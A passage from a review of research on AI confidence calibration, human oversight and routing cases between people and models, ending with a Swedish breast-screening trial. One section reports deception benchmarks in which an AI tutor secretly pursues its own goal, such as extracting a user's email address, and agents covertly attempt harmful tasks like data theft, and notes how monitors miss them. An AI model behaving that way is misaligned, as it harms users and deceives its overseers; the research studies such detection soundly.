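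The two sets also contained different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, so some of the difference could come from the puzzles. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend random order and probabilistic calibration for future studies. They also found that people rated calibrated advice as slightly more useful (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale) and suggest that people sensed the mismatch in the other cases. But high-confidence advice scored 2.48 and low-confidence advice 1.87, so a larger share of high-confidence answers in the calibrated set could produce the same gap.

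### How much discrimination reaches the reader

In the dot and puzzle experiments, people saw the AI's confidence as a number or a label, but users of a language model usually see only its text. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of a model's ability to separate its right and wrong answers carries over to people who read its text. The three models, all now old, were GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, tested on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, and GPT-4o mini, tested on trivia. The researchers calculated each model's confidence from its token probabilities, showed 122 people the answers with the models' ordinary explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right.

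In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that the models had written to sound unsure, somewhat sure or sure. The researchers assigned these styles without regard to the model's actual confidence. They then kept only the ratings for which the style matched the model's confidence, to simulate a model that describes its confidence honestly.

| Model | AUROC of model's confidence | AUROC of readers, ordinary wording | AUROC of readers, matched wording |
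|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so discrimination is measured here as the amount above 0.5. By this measure, readers had 33% to 41% of the models' discrimination with ordinary wording and 62% to 77% with matched wording. Some loss was unavoidable because three phrases can't express every difference between confidence levels.

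The matched figures are probably a little optimistic, because Steyvers and colleagues chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same ratings. For GPT-3.5, the average AUROC over all the cut-offs they tried was 0.65, still better than with ordinary wording. Calibration also improved, with the expected calibration error of GPT-3.5's readers falling from 0.26 to 0.15, compared with 0.10 for the model's own confidence. The study therefore shows the benefit of conveying more of what the model knows, but it doesn't separate the effect of better discrimination from that of better calibration.

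Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers but no better at telling right from wrong. In the second experiment, before any matching, their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with a single sentence stating only the answer and the model's confidence. Steyvers and colleagues offer two possible reasons why ordinary explanations hide doubt. Training on human preferences may reward long, convincing text, and a model that has committed to an answer may then write whatever best supports it.

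Matched wording helped people recognise which answers were doubtful, but it did not raise the accuracy of their own answers. People who answered the multiple-choice questions with GPT-3.5's help were right 51% of the time, against 52% for the model alone. With PaLM 2, the figures were 45% and 47%. When people overruled a model, they were right 33% of the time, while the answers they rejected were right 39% of the time.

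Most participants had no expertise in the subjects, so they were close to the limiting case in Li and Steyvers's theory. They could tell that an answer was probably wrong but had no better answer to give. An overseer who could look up the answer or ask a specialist could have acted on the same doubts.

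## Confidence that fits what the overseer already knows

Every animation in the dot experiment was about equally hard, so people had little idea which of their own answers to doubt, and the AI's confidence gave them mostly new information. Overseers of real work often know more. A tax lawyer reviewing a model's answers can see that a question about a new cross-border rule is risky, so low confidence on that answer only confirms what the lawyer already suspected. A model's confidence can be calibrated and separate right answers from wrong ones well, yet be low mainly on answers the overseer would have checked anyway.

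### Two equally good signals

Suppose again that 800 of 1,000 answers are right, and that the overseer marks 200 of the 1,000 as doubtful from their own reading. If 120 of those are wrong, then so are 80 of the 800 that look fine to the overseer.

Now compare two models with the same calibration error, resolution and AUROC as model B. Each gives 0.4 to 200 answers, of which 80 are right, and 0.9 to 800, of which 720 are right. The first gives 0.4 to exactly the answers the overseer already doubts. The second gives 0.4 to 60% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, whether or not the overseer doubts them:

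| Overseer's view | Second model's confidence | Answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 0.4 | 80 | 72 |
| Doubtful | 0.9 | 120 | 48 |
| Fine | 0.4 | 120 | 48 |
| Fine | 0.9 | 680 | 32 |

If a missed error counts as much as six checks, an overseer with no confidence values checks the 200 doubtful answers and misses 80 errors, for a total equivalent to 680 checks. The first model's confidence values don't change this result. With the second model's values, the overseer checks the 320 answers that either the overseer or the model doubts and misses 32 errors, for a total of 512. Any score based only on the model's confidence and the right answers would be the same for both models. To distinguish them, an evaluator would also need to record what the overseer thought before seeing the confidence values.

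### When calibrated confidence is hard to use

Calibrated confidence can also be hard to act on because of what the overseer already knows. In *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023), Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez analyse this problem for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient will benefit from a treatment. The person first forms their own confidence that the answer is yes, perhaps using information the AI lacks, and then sees the AI's confidence. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the person rational if an increase in either confidence never turns a yes into a no. They prove that even when the AI's confidence is perfectly calibrated, there are situations in which no rational person can make the best decisions.

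Their smallest example has six equally common kinds of case. The table adds illustrative figures for how often the answer is yes.

| Person's confidence in "yes" | AI's confidence 0.4 | AI's confidence 0.5 | AI's confidence 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | no cases | no cases |
| Medium | 20% | 80% | no cases |
| High | 80% | 20% | 80% |

The AI is calibrated because the answer in each column is yes as often as the AI's stated confidence implies. The person's confidence is sensible too, because the answer is yes 20% of the time when it is low, 50% when it is medium and 60% when it is high. But when the AI's confidence is 0.5, the answer is usually yes if the person's confidence is medium and usually no if it is high. The best rule is to answer yes in the first case and no in the second, which is right 80% of the time. A rational person who answers yes in the first case must also answer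 yes in the second, where their own confidence is higher, so they can be right at most 70% of the time. Using either confidence alone gives 60% accuracy.

A better model would not necessarily solve this. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the problem can remain even if the AI's confidence equals the true rate given everything in its input. The person may have information the AI lacks about cases the AI cannot tell apart, and that information can be misleading in some of them.

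The proof shows that such situations exist, not that they are common. It also depends on a narrow definition of "rational", which rules out trusting the AI less when its confidence is higher. More than half of the participants in Li and Steyvers's experiment with a reversed signal learned to do this.

### Aligning the model's confidence with the person's

Let h be the person's confidence in "yes" and b the AI's. The AI's confidence is perfectly human-aligned if, whenever h ≤ h′ and b ≤ b′,

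P(yes | h, b) ≤ P(yes | h′, b′)

If the chance of a yes never falls when either the person's or the model's confidence rises, a rational person can make the best possible decisions. A weaker version of this condition sets aside a share of up to α/2 of the cases at each level of the person's confidence, and lets the chance fall by up to α in the rest. If a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the best rational policy under this weaker condition is at most 2.5α worse than the best policy of any kind.

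Multicalibration can produce this alignment if the developer groups past cases by the person's level of confidence and recalibrates the AI separately at each level. In the six-case example, the AI would then show 0.2 or 0.8 depending on the person's confidence, and a rational person could be right 80% of the time. The person has to state their confidence before seeing the AI's, and the developer needs enough past cases for each combination of the two.

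After this recalibration, the model's confidence already takes the person's view into account, so the best policy is to act on it directly. Someone who doesn't know this may adjust it towards their own view and count that view twice.

Alignment doesn't guarantee that the AI's confidence adds anything to what the overseer already knows. Both models in the earlier example are perfectly aligned with the overseer, including the one that only repeats the overseer's doubts. The other model also shows that alignment doesn't require multicalibration. Its answers at 0.4 are right 10% of the time if the overseer doubts them and 60% of the time if not, but an answer is always more likely to be right when either the model or the overseer is more confident in it.

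Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested their theory on 15,063 judgments by 471 Americans, who had done the same four kinds of task that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. The alignment error in the table is the largest drop in the chance that the correct answer is yes from one group of cases to another where neither the person's confidence nor the model's is lower. AUROC here measures how well confidence separates cases where the answer is yes from cases where it is no.

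| Task | Largest alignment error | AUROC, AI alone | AUROC, people alone | AUROC, people with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.013 | 0.844 | 0.790 | 0.847 |
| Art | 0.058 | 0.867 | 0.727 | 0.820 |
| Sarcasm | 0.224 | 0.899 | 0.825 | 0.865 |
| Census | 0.298 | 0.800 | 0.773 | 0.799 |

The higher the AI's confidence was, the further people generally moved towards "yes", whatever they first thought, which supports the rationality assumption. The evidence that alignment improves decisions is weaker. People with the AI beat the AI alone only on the cities task, which was the best aligned, and only by 0.003. They nearly matched it on the census task, which was the worst aligned, but fell 0.047 short on the well-aligned art task. The tasks also differ in many other ways, and Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez say an experiment should vary alignment within a single task.

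### The card game

*Human-alignment influences the utility of AI-assisted decision making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played a card game. In each of 24 rounds, the computer drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Players saw 21 cards from the pile, guessed the colour of the drawn card and gave their confidence that it was red. They then saw the AI's confidence and could revise both their guess and their own confidence. They gained or lost a point each round, and each point was worth £0.12 at the end.

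For every value of the AI's confidence there were two piles, one with more red cards than the value implied and one with fewer, so the AI was calibrated by design. The researchers varied alignment by changing which cards people saw. One group saw a random selection. A second saw a selection biased towards the AI's confidence, so if the pile was redder than that confidence implied, people tended to see too many black cards. A third group had the opposite bias. The fourth had the same bias as the second, but the researchers had multicalibrated the AI's confidence using data from 302 of the participants. Each group had about 100 people. The calibration errors in the table come from the study's preprint.

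| Cards shown | Largest alignment error | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.06 | 0.055 |
| Biased away from the AI's confidence | 0.10 | 0.090 |
| Biased towards the AI's confidence | 0.20 | 0.036 |
| Biased towards it, AI multicalibrated | 0.12 | 0.033 |

The researchers counted a guess as good if it matched the more common colour in the pile. When people's first guess was bad, those in the two better-aligned groups ended with a good guess at least 15 percentage points more often than those in the worst-aligned group. When the first guess was good, the better-aligned groups kept it one or two points less often. Better calibration can't explain the gain, because the worst-aligned group had the lowest calibration error.

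However, these groups saw different cards. In the worst-aligned group, the AI's confidence in the more common colour was too low when the selection hid that colour, so the AI and the person erred in the same direction. With the opposite bias, the AI's confidence in the common colour was too high when people needed correcting. People and the AI also disagreed more often in the better-aligned groups, which gave the AI more chances to correct a bad guess. The 15-point gain therefore partly reflects how well the AI's errors offset the person's.

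The fourth group provides a cleaner test, because its players saw the same kinds of cards as the worst-aligned group and only the AI's confidence differed. Multicalibration raised the rate of good final guesses by two points, whether the first guess was good or bad. The evidence for this increase was strong when the first guess was good but weak when it was bad.

The theorem explains little of the difference between groups. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez calculated the best accuracy a rational player could have achieved from the two confidence values, and it barely varied between the groups. Alignment seems to have affected how close people came to that limit more than the limit itself.

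### Learning what to do with two confidence values

One possible reason is that aligned confidence is easier to learn from. Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, measure learning by regret, the total value lost compared with someone who knew the best policy from the start. With H levels of human confidence, B levels of AI confidence and T decisions, they prove that any learner can face a situation in which regret grows at least in proportion to

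√(H × B × T)

Under perfect alignment, they give a method whose regret grows at most in proportion to

√(H × T × log T)

With alignment, the number of AI confidence levels no longer affects how much there is to learn. A learner needs only one cut-off for each band of human confidence, and says yes whenever the AI's confidence is above it. The card game has 13 AI values and four bands, so the learner has to find four cut-offs instead of the best decision for each of 52 pairs of values.

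Corvelo Benz and colleagues then ran learning algorithms on the records of the card game and the four earlier tasks. Algorithms that searched for cut-offs had lower regret than one that learned each pair separately, in all four card-game groups and in every task except census. The alignment was not perfect in these data, but within each band of human confidence, the chance of a yes mostly rose with the AI's confidence, except on census.

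These learners were algorithms, so the results don't show how quickly people would learn. The algorithms also received the right answer after every decision, whatever it was. A bank, by contrast, never learns whether a customer it rejected would have repaid.

### Improving the overseer's own confidence

Comparing the overseer's confidence with the model's works only if the overseer's confidence is meaningful. In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's calibration over three studies. Participants predicted from a short profile whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the first study, with 94 people, those whose confidence was less well calibrated rejected more of the AI's right answers and accepted more of its wrong ones.

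The second study compared three ways to calibrate the confidence of 241 people who worked without an AI. Asking them why they might be wrong reduced their calibration error, but they found it mentally demanding. Letting them bet on their answers did not significantly reduce the error, but giving them feedback did, without making the task less pleasant. The feedback group answered 20 practice questions and saw the right answers, a note after each question on whether they had been over- or underconfident, and a summary comparing their confidence with their accuracy. People who received no help were less well calibrated than the feedback group but rated their own confidence as more appropriate.

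In the third study, 117 people worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time and displayed its confidence. Those who had received the feedback rejected fewer of the AI's right answers than the others did, accepted about as many wrong ones, and were more accurate in the end. When they disagreed with the AI, they more often followed whichever side was more confident. As a result, they made fewer errors when the AI's confidence was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one, and more errors when the reverse was true.

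It is unclear how much of the benefit came from calibration. People who had received the feedback were already right 78% of the time before they saw the AI's answers, and they did not improve significantly after seeing them. They had also practised 20 questions with the answers revealed, which may have taught them the task. On questions where the person and the AI first disagreed, final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups.

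### When people's confidence drifts towards the AI's

Working with an AI can also undo good calibration. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people each made the same kind of income predictions, 40 alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. The AI was right 80% of the time, and its confidence averaged 80.4%. People working alone were right 64% of the time.

People's average confidence moved closer to the AI's while they worked with it, and some of this shift remained when they worked alone again. The shift occurred whether people made the final decision, shared it with the AI or only watched the AI decide. The shift was weaker among people who learned the right answer after each question, and by the last stage their confidence was not significantly closer to the AI's than at the start.

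The drift towards the AI's confidence matters because that confidence suited the AI's accuracy, not the people's own. During the joint stage, 201 of the 270 people were overconfident but less confident than the AI, so moving towards it made their calibration worse. Another 25 were overconfident and more confident than the AI, so moving towards it improved their calibration. At the start, more accurate people were slightly more confident (a correlation of 0.17), but this correlation had practically disappeared by the second stage.

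When the AI acted as an adviser, people with worse calibration rejected more of its correct answers and made less accurate final decisions. A well-calibrated AI might therefore make overseers overconfident and less willing to accept its corrections.

Li and colleagues had no group that answered all 120 questions without an AI, so practice or differences between the sets of questions could explain part of the shift. They also measured average confidence, which doesn't show whether people lost their sense of which cases were doubtful. Still, everyone in the experiment answered before seeing the AI's judgment, and their confidence shifted anyway, so asking overseers to judge first may not be enough to keep their judgment independent.

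### A cautious display that taught people better

If people absorb an AI's general level of confidence, a deliberately cautious AI might correct their overconfidence. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (November 2026) tested this with 300 novices, who judged the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells and learned the truth after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they took a test without feedback or AI predictions.

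All three groups used an AI that was right about 94% of the time, but each group saw its output in a different form. One saw the original probabilities, which were too cautious for the AI's accuracy and had a calibration error of 0.036. Another saw recalibrated probabilities, which were mostly close to 0 or 1 and had an error of 0.005. The third saw only the label, "blast" or "non-blast".

| AI display | People's calibration error before | Calibration error on the test |
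|---|---|---|
| Original, cautious | 0.063 | 0.041 |
| Recalibrated | 0.062 | about the same |
| Category only | 0.067 | about the same |

Only the display that was badly calibrated for the model improved people's calibration. The novices had been far too confident, with almost half of their judgments either at most 10% or at least 90%. After seeing the cautious AI, they made fewer of these extreme judgments.

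The cautious AI made them less sure in general but did not help them see which cells deserved more doubt. Their resolution, or ability to tell the cells apart, rose by 0.010, which was not clearly more than in the other groups, and accuracy improved by about three points in every group. An exploratory analysis removed each person's general tendency to be too extreme. The adjusted judgments were hardly more informative (in Blackwell's sense) than before, and people who had seen probabilities gained no more than people who had seen only categories.

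The benefit depends on the learner, and a cautious display would probably harm people who were already underconfident. The experiment tested only novices, on one task in a single session. The participants never made a decision while seeing the AI's prediction, so the results don't show which display is best for someone overseeing the model.

For that purpose, caution has a clear drawback because an overseer who takes cautious figures at face value will check answers that are not worth checking, as with the Canadian analysts' forecasts. Vodrahalli and colleagues found that exaggerated confidence could improve people's decisions, so the best distortion for a joint decision may even be the opposite of the best one for teaching.

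*Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* proposes keeping the calibrated probability available and openly labelling any version altered for teaching. An organisation could use the cautious version in training and the calibrated one at work. But if overseers' confidence drifts as Li and colleagues found, they may become overconfident again while working with an AI that is justifiably sure of its answers. Feedback on the overseers' own judgments could counter this without changing the AI's confidence, but it probably has to address how confident they were as well as whether they were right. The blood-cell novices were told the correct answers for 100 cells, and two of the three groups were as overconfident on the test as before.

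## Using confidence to choose which cases a human reviews

Under delegation, no human reviews the cases that a rule leaves to the model. Computer scientists call designing such rules "learning to defer".

### When a person should take over

To get as many answers right as possible, the rule should send a case x to a person whenever

P(person is right | x) > P(model is right | x)

If the person's time is costly, the gap also has to be large enough to justify using it. The model's confidence is an estimate of the right-hand side only.

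Good discrimination in a model's confidence is neither enough for useful routing nor always necessary. Model B from the discussion of the Brier score is calibrated, with a confidence of 0.9 on 800 answers and 0.4 on the other 200. A reviewer who is right 70% of the time in both groups should take the 200 doubtful cases, which raises overall accuracy from 80% to 86%. A reviewer who finds the same questions hard, and is right 85% of the time in the larger group and 35% in the smaller, should take none, because the model is more accurate in both. Model A has a confidence of 0.8 on every answer. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time on 300 recognisable cases and 50% on the rest should still take those 300, which raises overall accuracy from 80% to 84.5%.

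Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, write the effect of routing as a sum:

accuracy with routing = model's accuracy + share of cases sent to a person that only the person gets right − share sent that only the model gets right

Routing does not affect accuracy on cases that the person and the model both get right or both get wrong. The router has to separate the cases that only the person gets right from those that only the model gets right.

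A perfect router would send the person every case that only the person gets right, but its accuracy can overstate what real routing could achieve. Suppose a model answers 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and the person answers by tossing a coin. The coin will be right on half of the model's errors, so a perfect router would reach 85% accuracy. But nobody can predict which tosses will be right, so the best real policy is to use the model's answer every time, which gives 70%.

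### Fact-checking, where routing helped

Jain and colleagues' fact-checking system sent people the 280 sentences on which its confidence fell below a threshold. Across all sentences, the AI was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority vote of several people was right 80.6% of the time. On those 280, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3% of the time. Using the human verdicts for the 280 corrected about 30 more sentences than it made wrong and raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

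These figures imply that the AI's accuracy fell from about 92% on the sentences it kept to 61% on those it passed to people, while people's accuracy fell only from about 82% to 71%. So low confidence marked sentences where people had the advantage. Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences, so the reported gain is probably slightly too high, although combining the AI with people also beat the AI alone at a range of other thresholds.

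They also tested nine ways of helping people with the low-confidence sentences. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Showing only its search results and quoted evidence helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. With that help, routing reached 91.3%.

In a later round, the average accuracy of individual raters working alone had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Routing, at 90.3%, was still more accurate than the AI, but the evidence no longer helped, and showing people the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. An organisation that tunes its routing and assistance to one group of reviewers therefore has to retest both as the reviewers improve.

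### The same idea on eight kinds of task

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried routing on a much wider range of work. They collected 1,886 questions from nine sources, then dropped one source because the AI, GPT-5-mini, answered 98.3% of its questions correctly, which left 1,586 for routing. The AI answered each question 20 times and stated its confidence each time. The 420 human raters, recruited online, also gave their confidence, and the researchers took a majority vote of up to three people per question.

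They recalibrated the AI's and the people's confidence with isotonic regression on 40% of the questions, chose the routing thresholds on the same questions, and tested the result on the other 952. The best rule used a person's answer only if the AI's confidence was below a threshold and no higher than the person's. Another rule, with separate thresholds for the AI and the person, did equally well.

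| Task | Test questions | People | AI | Best routing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (web research) | 180 | 69.4% | 86.7% | 88.3% |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 180 | 61.1% | 80.6% | 80.6% |
| BIG-Bench (reasoning puzzles) | 232 | 29.7% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 88 | 44.3% | 68.2% | 69.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 88 | 12.5% | 19.3% | 19.3% |
| Hidden Agenda (deception) | 60 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
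| SHADE-Arena (deception) | 64 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Web of Lies (deception) | 60 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 81.7% |
| All | 952 | 49.9% | 68.9% | 69.3% |

The overall gain of 0.4 points amounts to four questions, three from FACTS Search and one from GPQA Diamond. The possible gain was small, because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and routing captured only about a twentieth of it.

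Recalibration had worked reasonably well, reducing the AI's expected calibration error from 0.182 to 0.077 and its Brier score from 0.211 to 0.174. A constant confidence equal to the AI's accuracy would have had a Brier score of 0.214. The AI's confidence therefore contained information about whether it was correct, but some of that information may only have separated easy sources from hard ones.

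On the deception tasks, the AI's confidence contained almost no information about which of its judgments were right. Raters and the AI read transcripts of conversations or of agents at work and judged whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. The AI was right on 76.8% of the 306 transcripts. Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of calculating its confidence, and none had an AUROC above 0.53. The best recalibrated versions had a calibration error of about 0.05 and a Brier score of 0.180, slightly worse than the 0.178 that a constant confidence of 0.768 would have scored. The AI here is a real example of model A, and these tasks are the closest any of these studies comes to testing calibrated but uninformative confidence in oversight. Routing changed none of the three deception scores.

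People could still contribute on these tasks. In Hidden Agenda, where an AI tutor secretly pursues its own goal, people caught attempts to coax a researcher's email address out of the user, while the AI caught suspicious links. But the AI's confidence didn't indicate whether a transcript contained the kind of problem that people caught or the kind that the AI caught.

Some of the failure may come from the labels. In SHADE-Arena, an agent performs an ordinary task while secretly attempting a harmful one. A transcript counted as deceptive only if the harmful task succeeded. A rater who rightly found a failed attempt suspicious was therefore marked wrong, and no confidence measure could be expected to predict that. Shi and colleagues later found a transcript labelled innocent that contained the data theft a model had described.

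The study is also limited because it used one AI model and lay raters, who answered only an eighth of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam correctly. Specialists might have helped much more. The researchers had planned the study to detect an effect as large as the one on fact-checking. They estimate a 5.4% chance of detecting a gain as small as the 0.4 points they observed, barely above the usual 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no effect. The results therefore can't show whether routing helped slightly or not at all.

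### A larger test with a closer match

Shi and colleagues ran a follow-up with 3,957 questions from eight datasets, 416 raters and two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. This time people and AI were nearly equal, with a vote of three people right 62.5% of the time and Sonnet right 65.3%. Only the people were right on 12.7% of the questions and only Sonnet on 15.5%, so a perfect router would have been right 78.0% of the time.

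The researchers tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, recalibration method and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, routing averaged 0.3 points worse than using only the people or only the model, whichever was better.

That average includes one clear success, on FACTS Search, where Sonnet alone scored 81.2%, people alone scored 80.4%, and routing cases between them scored up to 86.2%. Gemini alone scored 89.2%, and routing between it and people added at most 0.4 points. Questions that people can settle by searching the web are the only kind of work on which routing has helped in all three studies.

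Whether a person should review a low-confidence answer can depend on the type of question. Shi and colleagues looked at questions where at most three of Sonnet's five answers agreed and only people or only Sonnet got the answer right. On questions about cultural knowledge, people were right on 33 and Sonnet on 17. On reasoning puzzles, people were right on 11 and Sonnet on 17. Sending all such cases to people would therefore improve accuracy on the cultural questions but reduce it on the puzzles.

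Confident errors caused the opposite problem. In one dataset, the task is to decide whether a household robot should carry out or refuse a request. On the unsafe requests, Sonnet gave the same wrong answer five times out of five in 39 cases that people got right, so a router based on agreement left all 39 with Sonnet. Across the three datasets on deception and unsafe actions, this router and two based on the question's content all missed the same 59% or so of the available human corrections, compared with only 3% or 4% on the other five datasets.

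Recalibration didn't solve this. It reduced the calibration error across all datasets combined to between 0.04 and 0.09, but the error within single datasets stayed at 0.14 to 0.18. The larger error applies to a router that handles only one kind of task.

Helping the raters could also make their answers less useful to a router. Raters who saw several candidate answers from Sonnet corrected 20.6% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, while those without help corrected 36.7%. Shi and colleagues can't confirm that they assigned raters to these conditions at random, so the help may not explain all of the difference.

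### How much a router has to know

A router has to estimate a person's chance of being right from groups of similar cases. Nalisnick and colleagues show that a router with calibrated estimates and access to the model's confidence makes the fewest possible errors if and only if no group mixes cases where the person is more likely to be right with cases where the model is.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions about leases and 100 about mergers, all with a confidence of 0.8, and is calibrated on each topic, getting 80 of each 100 right. A lawyer would get 95 of the lease questions right and 55 of the merger questions. A router that uses only the lawyer's average accuracy of 75% leaves every question to the model, for 160 right answers. A router that sends the lease questions to the lawyer and the merger questions to the model gets 175. To do this, it only needs information on whether the lawyer's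 accuracy on each topic is above or below 80%.

The more specialised a person's expertise, the finer the groups have to be. Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a router able to track all of an expert's knowledge might make the expert unnecessary, because it could answer the questions itself.

A harder limit is that the human may know things the router has no data on. Suppose a doctor is right about 95% of the patients they know well and 61% of the others, and sees equal numbers of each. The router has only the scans, so it estimates the doctor's accuracy at 78% and leaves every case to a model that is right 80% of the time. If it also had data on which patients the doctor knows well, it could send those to the doctor and the rest to the model, which would raise accuracy to 87.5%. No recalibration based on the scans alone can achieve that.

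This result is awkward for delegation, because hidden knowledge may be the best reason to involve a person. If a model makes the best possible use of its input, someone with the same input can't beat it. Human-aligned confidence requires asking the doctor for a judgment and their confidence first. That would reveal some of what the doctor knows, but it would also use up the time that routing was meant to save.

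Even without hidden knowledge, it is hard to predict when people will be right. Shi and colleagues trained an estimator for this on a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, and it reached an average AUROC of only 0.61 within datasets. They also used 794 questions to train a router directly on the difference between people's and Qwen's results. On more than 3,000 test questions, the router sent 95.8% to people and got 13 more right than always using people would have. It didn't consistently beat whichever of the two did better on each dataset.

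### Why two calibrated sources are not enough

Routing can be unsafe even when both the person and the model are calibrated. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove this for yes-or-no questions in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Any fixed rule that turns two or more calibrated probabilities into an answer will, in some situations, do worse than the least accurate source, unless it essentially always follows the same source.

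The rule "follow whoever is more confident" fails in these 15 cases:

| Cases | Person's confidence in "yes" | AI's confidence in "yes" | Right answer | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Yes | No |

Both sources are calibrated. When either gives 0.7, the answer is yes in 7 of 10 cases, and when either gives 0.4, it is yes in 2 of 5. Each source alone would get 10 of the 15 cases right, but the rule of following the more confident source gets only 7, because that source is always wrong when the two disagree. An overseer could not learn this from either source's calibration.

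The theorem proves that such situations exist, but not that they are typical. It also permits one kind of collaboration with a guarantee, in which one source decides and the other corrects only its "obvious" errors. This is safe if the second source intervenes only when it is certain, because a calibrated probability of 0 or 1 is never wrong. Any more ambitious collaboration requires evidence about how the two sources' errors overlap. Jain and colleagues had this evidence because they had measured people's accuracy on the sentences where the AI was unsure.

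### Training a model for the cases people accept

Another approach is to change the model instead of the routing rule. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) argue in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* that it can be worth giving up a little accuracy for more predictable performance. If an overseer accepts the model's confident answers and works out the other cases alone, the model's accuracy on those cases doesn't affect the result.

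Suppose the overseer accepts answers with a confidence above 0.9 and reviews the rest, judging 85% of them correctly. Both models in this example are calibrated and give 600 of 1,000 answers a confidence above 0.9.

| Model | Confident answers right | Other answers right | Model alone | With overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 558 of 600 | 300 of 400 | 85.8% | 89.8% |
| Less accurate | 588 of 600 | 240 of 400 | 82.8% | 92.8% |

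The less accurate model gives the better result because it makes fewer errors where nobody will check. Ordinary training counts every error, whether or not a person would have caught it. Bansal and colleagues instead train models to maximise the expected value of the team's decisions, given the effort of checking and the accuracy of the person and the model. This improved the expected value in experiments on several real datasets, and the most accurate model was not always the best for the team.

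The approach depends on knowing how the overseer behaves. If the overseer in the example also accepted the less accurate model's doubtful answers, the result would fall to 82.8%, below the other model's 85.8%. In *Training Human-AI Teams*, Mozannar develops methods that train the model to complement people and to hand decisions to them when that is best.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence from actual use comes from the MASAI trial of breast cancer screening, which randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every scan. In the AI group, according to Lund University, one or two radiologists read each scan, depending on an AI risk score. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

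Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) and their colleagues published the trial's final results in January 2026. They compared rates of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round or within two years of the last one. The rates were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without (HealthDay, 2026). The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was not meaningfully worse, and it did. The difference is only about 11 women and could easily be due to chance, although some news reports say that AI reduced these cancers by 12%.

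AI-supported screening also found a larger share of the cancers than standard screening, which found 73.8% (p = 0.031). epocrates, a medical reference service, reports that both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer. *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening* (Kohli, 2026) summarises earlier analyses, which found that the AI reduced radiologists' reading work by 44% and that AI-supported screening detected 29% more cancers.

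Routing was easier in this trial than in the oversight studies. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the AI never made the final decision. Its risk score only had to identify the scans where a second reading was most worthwhile, rather than predict whether the AI or a radiologist was more likely to be right. The trial can't show how much of the improvement came from this routing, because the radiologists also saw the AI's marks.
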